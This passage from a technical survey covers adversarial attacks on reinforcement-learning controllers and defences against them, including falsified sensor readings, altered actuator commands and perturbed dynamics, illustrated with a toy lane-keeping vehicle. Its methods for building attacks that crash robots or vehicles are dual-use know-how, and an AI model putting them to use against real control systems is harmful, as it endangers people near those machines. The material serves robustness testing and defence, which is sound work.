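Of the three rules, only the one whose commands change least lets the vehicle leave the road at e = 0.6. The vehicle drifts outwards by itself, and a rule that responds weakly to false readings also responds weakly to true ones. The most sensitive rule tolerates as much error as any policy can.

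### Computing an attack

An attacker who knows the policy network's weights can compute a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each input number on some score. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input number by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the score J:

s̃ = s + ε · sign(∇J(s)).

The score usually measures how far the policy's output has moved from its preferred action. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, credits Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration, in 2017, that such attacks badly degrade learned policies.

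A network responds nonlinearly to its input, so the best direction at the true observation may be a poor one at distance ε. Projected gradient descent therefore takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the result back into B(s) if it falls outside. In the 2020 experiments, ten such steps lowered an undefended policy's score in the video game Pong from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest, without changing any pixel by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. An attacker maximizing the difference between the new action and the old one first has to add a little random noise, because that difference is at its minimum at the true observation and the gradient there is zero.

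These methods look for a different action, which may not be harmful. A critic-guided attack uses an estimate of Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The attacker searches B(s) for the false state s̃ that minimizes Q(s, π(s̃)). The first argument must be the true state because the action takes effect there. An earlier version of the attack used the false state as the first argument, and correcting this made the attack more successful.

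Many training algorithms, including the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn only V(s), the value of being in a state. Attackers have therefore looked for the false state with the lowest V instead of the one that leads to the worst action. When the lane vehicle is at 0.8 and the reading can be wrong by 0.3, the reading with the lowest V is 1.1. But a reading of 1.1 makes the policy steer harder, which helps the vehicle. Q is −1.07 for a reading of 0.5, −0.83 for the true reading and −0.68 for 1.1, so the most harmful reading is 0.5.

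The 2020 paper avoids the training critic altogether. In its "robust Sarsa" attack, the attacker watches the fixed policy act, learns a separate estimate of Q from the record, and penalises that estimate for reacting sharply to small changes in the action. The average returns of two ordinary PPO policies, for simulated robots with one leg (Hopper) and two legs (Walker2d), varied greatly with the choice of attack:

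| Attack in the 2020 experiments | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 |
| Critic from training | 1,799 | 4,589 |
| Largest change in action | 1,505 | 4,469 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 |

The budget was the same in every row. A tester who tried only the first three attacks on Walker2d, two of which are not random, would have called the policy robust.

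Since the attacker's problem is an MDP, the attacker can also be trained by reinforcement learning. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) traces this approach to two methods, SA-RL and PA-AD. In SA-RL, a network learns to produce the false observation directly. In PA-AD, the learned part chooses only the direction of the attack and a separate optimiser finds the perturbation that achieves it, which makes the search much smaller. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still uses trained attackers, testing defended policies by freezing each one and training a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q for every available action, to attack it. Trained attackers also serve as opponents in robust training, but *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that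 an attacker that is too strong can make the task impossible to learn.

Trained attackers struggle with images because each observation contains so many numbers, more than 6,000 in an Atari game, as Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker first trains a "deceptive" policy that acts directly in the environment and seeks the lowest return, then uses gradients to find false observations that make the victim imitate that policy. The first stage does not account for the budget, so the deceptive policy may choose actions that no permitted observation can make the victim take.

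He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to choose each perturbation based on earlier ones. It outperformed the existing reward-based baseline by about 3%. If the victim has no memory, the best attack depends only on the current state, so knowing earlier perturbations cannot improve it. For such victims, the 3% measures how far the baseline fell short of the optimum.

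### Choosing which measurements to falsify

The usual budget allows the attacker to change every input number by the same amount, but some numbers matter more than others. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal and avoid hazards. Spreading the perturbation evenly over all the robot's measurements made it wander a little, but it still reached the goal. Concentrating the same budget on measurements of what lay in front of the robot made it run into hazards, and it never reached the goal.

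Zhang and colleagues' attack, STAR, learns which numbers in the observation to change most. A gradient gives the direction of each change, as in the fast gradient sign method. A second network, the mask, marks some numbers as critical in the current state, and STAR changes these by a larger share of ε than the rest. They train the mask by reinforcement learning to lower the victim's return over the whole run. Under their formula, no number changes by the full ε, so any advantage over the simpler attacks does not come from larger changes.

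They tested STAR on PPO policies, each with 34 inputs, for two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. On ANYmal, with ε = 0.1, the average reward per step was 1.141 without an attack, 1.128 under random noise, 0.782 under the best competing gradient attack and 0.714 under STAR, a drop of 37% from the reward without an attack. The paper gives this drop as 45% because it divides ANYmal's loss by Aliengo's baseline. On Aliengo, with ε = 0.025, the reward fell from 0.941 to 0.674 under the best competitor and to 0.622 under STAR, a drop of 34%. STAR's lead on Aliengo is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, about 0.08.

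Falls matter more for safety than reward does. Under attack, ANYmal's fall rate rose from 0.025% of control steps to 0.746%. At 100 steps a second, that is from one fall every 40 seconds to one about every 1.3 seconds. Aliengo's rose from 0.464% to 1.420%, but 0.464% already implies a fall every 2.2 seconds without an attack. If that figure is right, the Aliengo policy was already unreliable, so the ANYmal result is better evidence.

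STAR concentrated its changes on body orientation and the front legs, in a pattern that repeated over time, possibly in step with the robot's gait. An engineer could use this pattern to decide which sensors to duplicate. Zhang and colleagues also give theoretical conditions for a successful attack, but these depend on the sum, over all actions, of the difference between the action probabilities with and without the attack. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so this quantity is always zero, and only the experiments support STAR.

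### Changing what an image means

Adding faint noise to every pixel of a camera image does not change the positions of the pedestrians it shows. Sun and Zheng observe that most images altered in this way are "invalid", meaning they match no state the game or simulator could reach. A defence can exploit this by training a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images, and using it to clean each observation before it reaches the policy. Such defences withstand pixel noise even when the perturbation budget, the maximum change allowed, is large.

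Sun and colleagues used the same kind of model in an attack called SHIFT. Their diffusion model learns to generate the next image from the last few images and actions. During an attack, the attacker steers the model towards images that make the victim choose an action with a low Q in the true state. The attacker also keeps the images realistic by penalising any that a separate network, trained on normal images, cannot reproduce well. The attacker has to train a new diffusion model for each environment but can reuse it against different policies.

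SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each image from the true history. In a driving simulator, it deleted the pedestrians and bicycles from a crossing and left the rest of the scene in place. SHIFT-I generates each image from the history shown to the victim, so together the images depict a journey that did not happen. In the same scene, it showed the car already past the crossing.

In AirSim, the driving simulator, an undefended policy scored 40.3 without an attack. When SHIFT-I was applied at every step, that policy and five defended ones scored between 0.6 and 6.2. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the undefended policy scored 34.1 without an attack, and the six policies scored between 10.6 and 20.2 under SHIFT-I. The comparison with older attacks used one of the policies with a diffusion defence. In Freeway, projected gradient descent with a budget of 15/255 changed that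 policy's chosen action on 3% of steps, and the policy scored 29.0. SHIFT-I changed the action on 51% of steps, and the policy scored 10.6.

Sun and colleagues also report that SHIFT's images look more natural than those of the other attacks, but one of their measures is the error of the same network that guided the generation, which favors SHIFT. More usefully, they observe that every attack they know of achieves at most two of the three properties an attacker wants in false images: changing the meaning of the scene, following on from what the victim has already seen, and staying close to the truth. SHIFT-O loses some continuity because objects vanish abruptly. SHIFT-I's images do not stay close to the truth, and a single genuine image would expose the attack.

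### Attacking only some of the steps

An attacker need not falsify every observation, and can sometimes do more harm by leaving one unchanged. Qiaoben and colleagues construct a grid in which the best and worst routes share a step. An attack that always forces a change of action diverts the agent at that step and so keeps it away from the worst outcome.

More often, most steps simply matter little. A common measure of a step's importance is the gap between the highest and the lowest Q among the available actions. If the gap is small, a wrong action costs little. SHIFT uses this measure to pick its moments when it may attack only a quarter of the steps. The scores of the undefended policy under SHIFT-O show how much the result depends on the task:

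| Task | No attack | Every step | At most a quarter of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.6 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354.0 | 55.0 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 |

Attacking a quarter of the steps is as effective as attacking all of them in Pong, where a single missed ball irreversibly loses the point. In Doom, a shooting game, the policy mostly recovers. SHIFT-I is more effective than SHIFT-O in several of these tasks under the same limit on attacked steps, but the comparison favors SHIFT-I because it also sends generated images during the other steps to keep the false observations consistent.

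The lane vehicle resembles Doom more than Pong. Starting from 0.8, it survives any single reading that is wrong by up to 0.8, but two such readings in a row at the start can take it off the road. Perturbing a few well-timed steps is enough when the damage is irreversible or grows by itself, but an attacker has to keep perturbing the observations of a controller that corrects its own errors.

### Does a norm bound describe a real sensor attack?

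Most of these experiments limit the attacker with a norm bound, a cap on the size of the difference between the true and the false observation. The practice began in image classification, where a small cap meant that a person would not notice the change. Few controllers have a person comparing their inputs with reality, so this justification mostly does not apply to them.

A norm bound describes ordinary measurement error, such as a position fix that is off by a few metres or an angle sensor that is off by a fraction of a degree, and the worst combination of such errors is worth knowing. But a single ε for all inputs is crude, because it makes every sensor wrong at once and its meaning depends on the units. The 2020 robot experiments applied ε after rescaling the inputs. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026),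 which studies attacks meant to raise the safety cost, applies it to the raw measurements, so equal values of ε in the two papers do not represent equal errors.

Faults such as the Schiphol reading fit an error budget much less well. In the lane example, no error within the budget of 0.6 can cause a loss, but if the sensor sticks at zero, a vehicle that starts at 0.8 leaves the road in two steps. The sensor's error is 0.8 at the first step and 0.96 at the second, both over the budget. If the vehicle had started near the middle, the error would have started within the budget and then exceeded it.

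Deliberate attacks fit the set B(s) worst. An intruder who controls the link between sensor and policy can send any value, but risks detection. A plausible limit would therefore exclude readings that contradict earlier ones or disagree with another sensor. B(s) depends only on the current state, so it cannot express this limit unless the modeller adds past observations to the state. Sun and colleagues partly impose such a limit by requiring false images to follow on from earlier ones. "Illusory" attacks also do so, since the whole sequence of false observations must have the same statistics as a normal run, but Sun and colleagues note that these attacks do not scale to images.

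SHIFT assumes an attacker who knows the policy and its defences, sees the true state in real time and replaces whole camera images. Malware in the camera software might manage this, but someone with a laser or a printed sign has far coarser control over the image. SHIFT therefore doesn't model a physical attack, and all its experiments ran in games and simulators.

Carlini and colleagues' argument for norm bounds as a minimum test still holds, and a policy that fails under tiny errors needs fixing whoever causes them. Passing the test is much weaker evidence about a policy's robustness than failing it. In 2020 a defended Pong policy kept its perfect score of 21 under pixel changes of up to 1/255, but in Sun and colleagues' experiments a policy trained with the same defence scored −21 under SHIFT-O.

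## Perturbed actions

When an adversary alters commands, the policy still receives the true state and chooses its action normally, but the controlled system executes a different one. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) writes the executed action as a function of the policy's output, ã = f(π(s)), and lists actuator noise, a limited power range and actuator failure as causes. An intruder on the link between controller and motor can also alter the action deliberately.

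When an adversary alters an action, the policy can often correct the resulting error because the next observation shows where the system went. Recovery depends on whether the corrections are strong enough and arrive in time. An adversary who falsifies observations, by contrast, can hide a drift for the whole run.

### The lane vehicle with a faulty actuator

Suppose the steering motor of the lane vehicle adds an error dₜ of at most e to every command. The loop becomes

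xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − 0.7xₜ + dₜ = 0.5xₜ + dₜ.

The worst error pushes the vehicle outwards at full size on every step, so |xₜ₊₁| = 0.5|xₜ| + e, and the deviation approaches 2e. With e = 0.6, a vehicle that starts in the middle of the lane moves to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, leaving the road at the third step. From 0.8, it leaves the road in two steps. No false reading within a budget of 0.6 could cause a loss, but the vehicle is safe against action errors only up to e = 0.5.

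The two budgets have different units, so this does not make the actuator the weaker component. Within the lane, readings go up to 1 and commands up to 0.7. The vehicle tolerates the same relative error in each signal, about 71% of the signal's range. A tester comparing components should therefore set each budget from the errors that component can plausibly produce, for example from its rated accuracy or known faults.

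Steering harder helps more here than it did against false readings. The rule −1.2x aims for the middle at every step, so the deviation never exceeds e and the vehicle tolerates errors up to 1. No policy can do better, because the adversary can always push the vehicle a distance e further out than the policy aims. The gentle rule −0.4x lets the deviation approach 5e, so the vehicle tolerates errors only up to 0.2.

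### Replacing an action or blending it

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two models of an altered action. In both, the agent picks an action a, the adversary picks an action ā, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's influence.

- In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the system executes ā with probability α and a otherwise.
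- In the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the system executes the mixture (1 − α)a + αā at every step.

Tessler and colleagues liken the first model to a sudden push and the second, noisy model to a constant force, such as the added weight when a robot is heavier than expected. They describe the noisy model as adding a perturbation to the action, but the formula is a weighted average, so it also weakens the agent's own command, and the change, α(ā − a), depends on that command.

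A survey by Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) swaps the two names, calling the added perturbation "probabilistic" and the occasional replacement "noisy", so readers need to check which formula a source uses. The survey also credits the models to "Chen et al.", using Tessler's first name in place of the surname.

The two models can have the same average effect but very different consequences for safety. Suppose the lane vehicle's steering ranges from −1 to 1, α is 0.1, and the adversary always steers fully outwards. At position 0.8, the policy commands −0.56. In the noisy model, the motor executes 0.9 × (−0.56) + 0.1 = −0.404, and the vehicle moves to 0.56. If this continues, it settles at about 0.23, well inside the lane. In the probabilistic model, the average steering is also −0.404, but the vehicle moves to 0.4 with probability 0.9 and to 1.96 with probability 0.1. A single takeover puts it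 off the road from any position on that side of the lane, so the chance of a loss within ten steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### The best policy under each model

In the probabilistic model only one of the two players acts at any step, so their choices separate. The best worst-case return from state s satisfies

V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q(s, a) + α min over ā of Q(s, ā),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return if the system executes a in state s and both players do their best from then on. The agent's best action doesn't depend on what the adversary would do at the same step. Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is therefore optimal, as in an ordinary MDP, and that the return is the same whichever player has to commit first. The optimal policy can still differ from the ordinary one, because V includes the risk of later takeovers and so favors states from which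 a takeover does less harm.

*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) proves that a deterministic optimal policy also exists for runs of fixed length. It presents a learning algorithm whose data requirements grow at the lowest possible rate.

In the noisy model, the system executes a weighted average of the agent's and the adversary's actions, and a deterministic policy may not be optimal. Tessler and colleagues show this with a process that has a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. Suppose the adversary's weight α is 0.25. If the agent always picks 1, the adversary picks −1, the system executes 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the reward is 0.25. If the agent picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary's best choice is 0. The system then executes 0.75 or −0.75, and the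 reward is about 0.56.

The coin toss helps only because the adversary has to choose without seeing the result. An adversary that sees each command can pick the opposite sign every time and bring the reward back to 0.25. Against such an adversary, a deterministic policy is again sufficient. An intruder on the command link would normally see each command before changing it, so randomness gives little protection against that attack, even though this model might seem to describe it.

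In both of Tessler and colleagues' models of altered actions, a single policy achieves the best worst-case return from every starting state, because the policy still receives the true state and can select actions separately for each one. In the state-adversarial MDP, there may be no policy that is best from every state.

### Budgets spread over actuators and time

A fixed α gives the adversary the same influence at every step. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai et al., 2019) studies an attacker who can choose how to distribute a limited perturbation budget across action dimensions and time steps. The attacker can change the controller's commands, knows the policy network's weights and can run the training simulator.

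The simpler attack, called myopic, adds a perturbation δₜ of size at most b to the command at each step. The attacker finds δₜ by projected gradient descent on an estimate of the return. How the attack divides the perturbation among the actuators depends on how one measures size. If size is Euclidean length, the best small attack perturbs each actuator in proportion to its influence on the return. If it is the sum of the absolute changes, the best small attack perturbs only the most influential actuator.

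The look-ahead attack has a total budget B for a window of several steps:

1. The attacker runs a copy of the agent and simulator to the end of the window and calculates a perturbation for each step.
2. It shrinks the sizes of these perturbations until together they fit B, which gives every step its own allowance.
3. It applies only the first perturbation to the real system.
4. It subtracts what it has spent and plans again for the steps that remain.

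For the same total budget, the look-ahead attack reduced the agents' performance significantly more than the myopic one. The lane vehicle shows why timing matters. Suppose it starts at 0.8 and the attacker has a total budget of 1.2 over four steps. If the attacker applies 0.3 at each step, the vehicle moves to 0.70, 0.65, 0.63 and 0.61 and stays in the lane. But slightly more than 0.6, half the budget, puts it off the road if applied at the first step. A test that caps only the perturbation per step can miss a single large perturbation, while a test that caps only the total allows perturbations that the motor could not produce. A threat model for actuators should therefore normally state both limits.

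Both attacks are weaker than they could be. The simulated run in the first step uses the policy's unperturbed commands, so the plan ignores where the earlier perturbations would have taken the system. Replanning at every step partly corrects this. The estimate of return is a more serious problem. The attacker uses Q if the agent learns it, but for an agent trained by a policy method such as PPO, Lee and colleagues use the probability that the policy gives to each action, assuming that improbable actions are bad. This assumption can fail because, as with false readings, a large change in the action can help the vehicle.

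### Training against altered actions

Tessler and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots together with a second network that acted as the adversary, mostly with α = 0.1. On most tasks, policies trained under either model did better than ordinarily trained ones when the robot's mass changed or when random actions replaced some of the policy's own. They also did better without any perturbation, which suggests that the adversary partly helped learning in general. Because the tests used random replacements and changed masses, they are weak evidence of how the policies would handle a worst-case attack on the actuators.

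The exception was a pole-balancing task, where the probabilistic model did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task at all. The noisy model was also hard to tune, since small changes in the training settings could change its performance radically.

Letting an adversary move a real robot during training is dangerous. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Klima and colleagues that includes the adversary only in the estimate of future return, using a formula much like the one for V above, so the system never executes an adversarial action. Tessler and colleagues tried a similar separation with their deep networks and found that the noisy model kept most of its benefit, while the probabilistic model needed the adversary to act during training.

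The right value of α is difficult to find. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, trained with the noisy model and found that a strong adversary (α = 0.2) lowered performance on some tasks under normal conditions, while a weak one (α = 0.01) gave less robustness to changed masses. Their method, A2P, starts α at 0.1 and adjusts it during training according to the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's. Their formula raises α when this distance falls below its running average, although they explain that the attack should weaken when the two actions are close. Raising α may still be sensible, because the blended action changes less when the two actions are similar.

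Liu and colleagues trained five policies for each of four simulated robots and tested them in 121 combinations of mass and friction per robot. A2P did better overall than both ordinary training and training with a fixed coefficient. The tests did not alter the actions, so they show only that training with perturbed actions can help against changed dynamics.

The study's figures for Hopper, the one-legged robot, come from an attack on observations. With the best setting of β, which controls how slowly the running average changes, the reward fell 14% under attack, from 3,043 to 2,621. With β = 0 it fell 41%, from 2,678 to 1,590. But at β = 1 the average stays at its initial value of zero, so the adversary's influence can only shrink, according to the printed formulas. The reward at that setting was still 2,972 without the attack and 2,566 under it. Both figures are close to those for the best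 setting, and the differences are well within the variation between runs. The Hopper figures are therefore weak evidence that the adaptive adversary caused the robustness.

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, tested altered actions. They multiplied the torque command at each joint by 1 + δ, with a separate δ for each joint that stayed the same throughout a run. This represents a motor that is persistently too weak or too strong. The limit on |δ| was 0.3 for Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah, and 0.5 for the four-legged Ant. They searched for harmful values using differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones.

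The original policies came from offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed record of earlier runs, here those of an expert. Such training discourages actions that are rare in the record. This is a handicap when a motor fails, because a joint that delivers only 70% of its torque needs a command about 1.43 times as large, and the record may contain no such command. Ayabe and colleagues therefore continued training in the simulator, with perturbations aimed at the original policy. In their scores, 0 is the level of a random policy and 100 that of an expert:

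| Robot | Policy | No perturbation | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Original | 111.1 | 62.9 | 13.7 |
| Hopper | Fine-tuned | 84.3 | 89.3 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Original | 96.6 | 75.0 | 12.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Fine-tuned | 89.7 | 73.8 | 55.3 |
| Ant | Original | 119.9 | 86.6 | −21.0 |
| Ant | Fine-tuned | 130.0 | 99.6 | 91.6 |

Before the defence, adversarial torque errors of at most 30% reduced Hopper's score by almost 90% and made Ant do worse than a random policy. Random errors within the same limits reduced scores far less.

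Only part of the recovery came from training with adversarial perturbations. Under attack, HalfCheetah reached 41.0 after further training with no perturbations and 51.7 after training with random ones, close to the 55.3 in the table for adversarial ones. The choice of perturbation mattered more for the other two robots. Training with random perturbations gave 57.4 for Hopper and 56.2 for Ant, compared with 83.5 and 91.6 with adversarial ones. Ayabe and colleagues searched for new perturbations for the evaluation, but a perturbation that is bad for one policy may be mild for another, so the fine-tuned scores approximate a worst case only if the search targeted the fine-tuned policies.

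Hopper lost 27 points without perturbations. To reduce this loss, Ayabe and colleagues tried raising the probability of a perturbation when the policy's score improved and lowering it when the score fell. After three million training steps, Hopper scored 97.5 without perturbations and 81.5 under attack. After two million steps, its score without perturbations had been only 75.0, so the benefit seems to depend on when training stops.

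### Delay, lag and saturation

Ayabe and colleagues exclude action delays and actuator saturation from their method because neither can be modeled as a fixed multiplier or as an added error of limited size.

Saturation means that the actuator cannot exceed some maximum output. Suppose the lane vehicle's steering cannot exceed 0.15 in either direction. At a deviation of 0.2, the policy commands −0.14 and the motor executes it exactly. At 0.8, the policy commands −0.56 but the motor delivers only −0.15, an error of 0.41. This is within the 0.5 that the vehicle tolerates, but the vehicle drifts outwards, which increases the command and therefore the error. The vehicle leaves the lane at the ninth step. It would have passed an added-error test with a budget of 0.41.

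A delayed actuator executes an earlier command, while a lagging one moves only part of the way towards each new command, so its action also depends on earlier commands. As with stale readings, the modeller has to enlarge the state, in this case by adding the commands still in progress.

A one-step delay changes the lane vehicle's loop to xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − kxₜ₋₁, where k is the strength of the steering rule. Starting from 0.8 with no command in progress, the three rules behave as follows:

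| Rule | Largest sensor error without a loss | Largest action error without a loss | Effect of a one-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4o | 0.50 | 0.20 | Returns to the middle |
| −0.7o | 0.71 | 0.50 | Returns to the middle |
| −1.2o | 0.83 | 1.00 | Leaves the road at the fourth step |

Of the three rules, the strongest handles both kinds of added error best, but it is the only one that a short delay makes unstable. It keeps correcting for a position that the vehicle has already left, and each swing is larger than the last. A designer who tested only added errors would choose this rule. Raising the error budget to cover the delay isn't a good remedy. For the rule −0.7o, the delay amounts to an error of 0.56 at the first step, and the rule would fail a test with added errors that large even though it copes with the delay.

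### Errors after a safety filter

Some controllers have a safety filter between the policy and the actuator. The filter predicts the result of each command and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. For the lane vehicle, the filter could require |1.2x + a| ≤ 1. At x = 0.8 this permits commands from −1.96 to 0.04, so the policy's command of −0.56 passes unchanged.

Suppose an attacker adds 0.7 to the command. If this happens before the filter, the filter receives 0.14, reduces it to 0.04, and the vehicle stops at the edge of the lane. If it happens after the filter, the motor executes 0.14 and the vehicle moves to 1.10, off the road. The filter works correctly in both cases, but in the second the vehicle executes a different command from the one the filter checked.

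Placing the filter as close to the motor as possible leaves less of the command link exposed, but does not protect against a faulty motor. The filter can also keep a margin for errors added after it. If it requires |1.2x + a| ≤ 1 − e, no added error of up to e can take the vehicle out of the lane. For e = 0.6, the predicted deviation must not exceed 0.4, so at the edge of the lane the command must be 0.8 instead of the policy's 0.7. The motor must be strong enough to deliver this larger command. The reading of x must also be correct, because the filter uses the same sensor as the policy.

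## Perturbed dynamics, and when one class can be rewritten as another

A robot that picks up a heavy load, or a car that reaches an icy road, may have accurate sensors and obedient motors and still not respond as it did in training. The policy receives the true state and the system executes the chosen action, but the next state is different. For the lane vehicle, suppose the growth factor rises from 1.2 to 1.2 + D. With the rule −0.7o the loop becomes

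xₜ₊₁ = (1.2 + D)xₜ − 0.7xₜ = (0.5 + D)xₜ.

The vehicle still returns to the middle if D is below 0.5. Above 0.5, it drifts outwards unless it starts exactly in the middle. With D = 0.6, a vehicle that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.88, 0.97 and then 1.06, leaving the road at the third step.

### The worst case over a set of dynamics

A designer seldom knows D exactly but may know a range for it. A robust MDP replaces the single transition function T with a set U of possible ones, the uncertainty set, and asks for the policy with the best return under the worst member of the set:

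max over π of min over T in U of E[Σγᵗrₜ].

For a fixed policy, only the minimum remains. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace the idea to the 1970s and its modern form to two papers from 2005. They also explain that optimising against estimated probabilities is risky because the optimiser tends to pick actions whose results are overestimated, so the policy does worse in use than expected.

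The worst case depends on how freely the adversary can combine its choices. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, it picks the transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair. In an s-rectangular set, it picks them separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in that state may be linked. Ou and Bi describe the difference as one of timing, where the (s,a)-rectangular adversary chooses after seeing the action and the s-rectangular adversary chooses before seeing it.

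*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small process. From a start state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action has these probabilities reversed. Both states lead back to the start, and only the good one gives a reward. Suppose the adversary may choose any p from 0 to 1. It can then deny all reward to a policy that always takes the same action, but a policy that picks its action by coin toss reaches the good state half the time whatever p is. If the adversary could choose a separate p for each action, it could deny all reward to every policy. This fits the general results cited in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026). Deterministic policies suffice under (s,a)-rectangularity, while s-rectangularity may require random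 ones.

Physical uncertainty is often not rectangular. A robot's mass, for example, is the same in every state, but a rectangular set would let the robot be heavy in states where weight makes it hard to stop and light in states where lightness makes it easy to topple, within one run. The computed worst case can therefore be physically impossible.

This is worth accepting because it makes the worst case easier to compute. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that, with no structure on the set, finding or even approximating the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient on all such problems. Pérez proves that the same evaluation takes only polynomial time for (s,a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities. Using a rectangular set that contains the true one also cannot make the worst case look milder than it is. For the lane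 vehicle with the rule −0.7o, both sets give the same worst case, because the largest D is the worst at every position.

The adversary may pick the dynamics once per run or again at every visit to a state. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) calls the first case static uncertainty and the second dynamic uncertainty. A load that stays on the robot fits the static case, and gusts of wind are closer to the dynamic one.

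### An opponent that applies forces

Most exact algorithms for robust MDPs need a finite list of states, which a walking robot does not have. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) observed that a modelling error acts like an extra force. Instead of listing every parameter that might differ from the simulator, they trained a second agent to push the robot.

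In their method, RARL, both agents observe the true state at each step. The first chooses the motor commands, and the second chooses forces applied at points fixed by the designer, such as the robot's feet. The second agent's reward is the negative of the first's, which makes training a two-player zero-sum game. Training alternates between the agents, keeping one frozen while the other learns. The budget is the largest force the second agent may apply.

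The adversary can learn pushes that a designer might not think of. When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up. A push the other way would have let the cart slow down and recover.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. On four simulated robots, the RARL policies had a higher average return than ordinary ones even when nothing disturbed them. The best single policies differed less. On Walker2d, the best RARL policy had a return of 5,854 and the best ordinary one 5,418, while on Hopper the returns were 3,590 and 3,614. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from fewer failed training runs. RARL policies also coped better when the robot's mass or the friction of the floor changed. But Pinto and colleagues tested a grid of values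 for these two parameters rather than searching for the worst dynamics, so the result shows only that training against forces helps with some changes in dynamics.

### The link to H-infinity control

Pinto and colleagues took their idea from H-infinity control, a branch of robust control that rates a controller by how much it can amplify a disturbance. If wₜ is the disturbance and yₜ the output that should stay small, the H-infinity gain is the square root of

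max over w ≠ 0 of Σyₜ² / Σwₜ²,

for a system that starts at rest. Take the lane vehicle starting in the middle, with xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + wₜ and its deviation as the output. A long steady push of size w moves it out to 2w, and no other pattern of pushes does worse in proportion, so the gain is 2.

This gain also determines how much model error the controller can tolerate. By the small-gain theorem, a standard result of robust control, a loop with gain 2 stays stable if whatever feeds its output back as a disturbance has a gain below 1/2. A change D in the growth factor feeds back a disturbance of D times the vehicle's deviation, so the theorem guarantees stability for D below 0.5, the same limit found above. For the rules −0.4o and −1.2o, the gains are 5 and 1, and the limits on D are 0.2 and 1.

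The gain can be found by solving a game. For a fixed level g, the disturbance maximises Σyₜ² − g²Σwₜ² and the controller minimises it. If the controller can keep this total from ever becoming positive, its gain is at most g. For linear systems with quadratic costs the game is well understood, and Sun and Jia (2024), in *Robust policy iteration for continuous-time stochastic H∞ control problem with unknown dynamics*, solve a version of it from recorded data alone. Even in this setting, simple gradient steps by both players may fail, according to *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which instead uses a double-loop algorithm with a convergence guarantee. RARL trains neural networks on nonlinear robots, so no such guarantee applies to it.

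RARL also lacks the term −g²Σwₜ², which penalizes the disturbance for its size. It only caps each force, so the adversary incurs no penalty for using larger forces within the cap.

### Rewarding the adversary for efficiency

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, try to restore that restraint without having to choose g. Their method, CoDRA, trains both agents on the ratio

(total discounted cost) / (total discounted squared disturbance),

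which the controller tries to lower and the adversary to raise. "Cost" here means the penalty for tilting and straying from the centre, not a count of safety violations. The program works with the logarithm of the ratio. The controller then improves in the same direction as in ordinary adversarial training, but the adversary gains from a stronger push only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared disturbance.

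Taken literally, the ratio is optimized by an adversary that does almost nothing. A run that starts slightly off balance has some cost even without a disturbance, so a tiny disturbance makes the ratio enormous. The algorithm bounds this effect by dividing each part of the update by an estimate of that part's current size plus 1. Lee and Lee state that H-infinity control is only the motivation and that the ratio gives no formal guarantee.

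They compared CoDRA with six other training methods on two simulated pendulums, using 20 random seeds for each. The adversary pushed the pole sideways during training. In the tests, a constant force replaced it, or the masses of the links changed. On the double pendulum, a run ended with a penalty of 10 if the tip fell below one metre:

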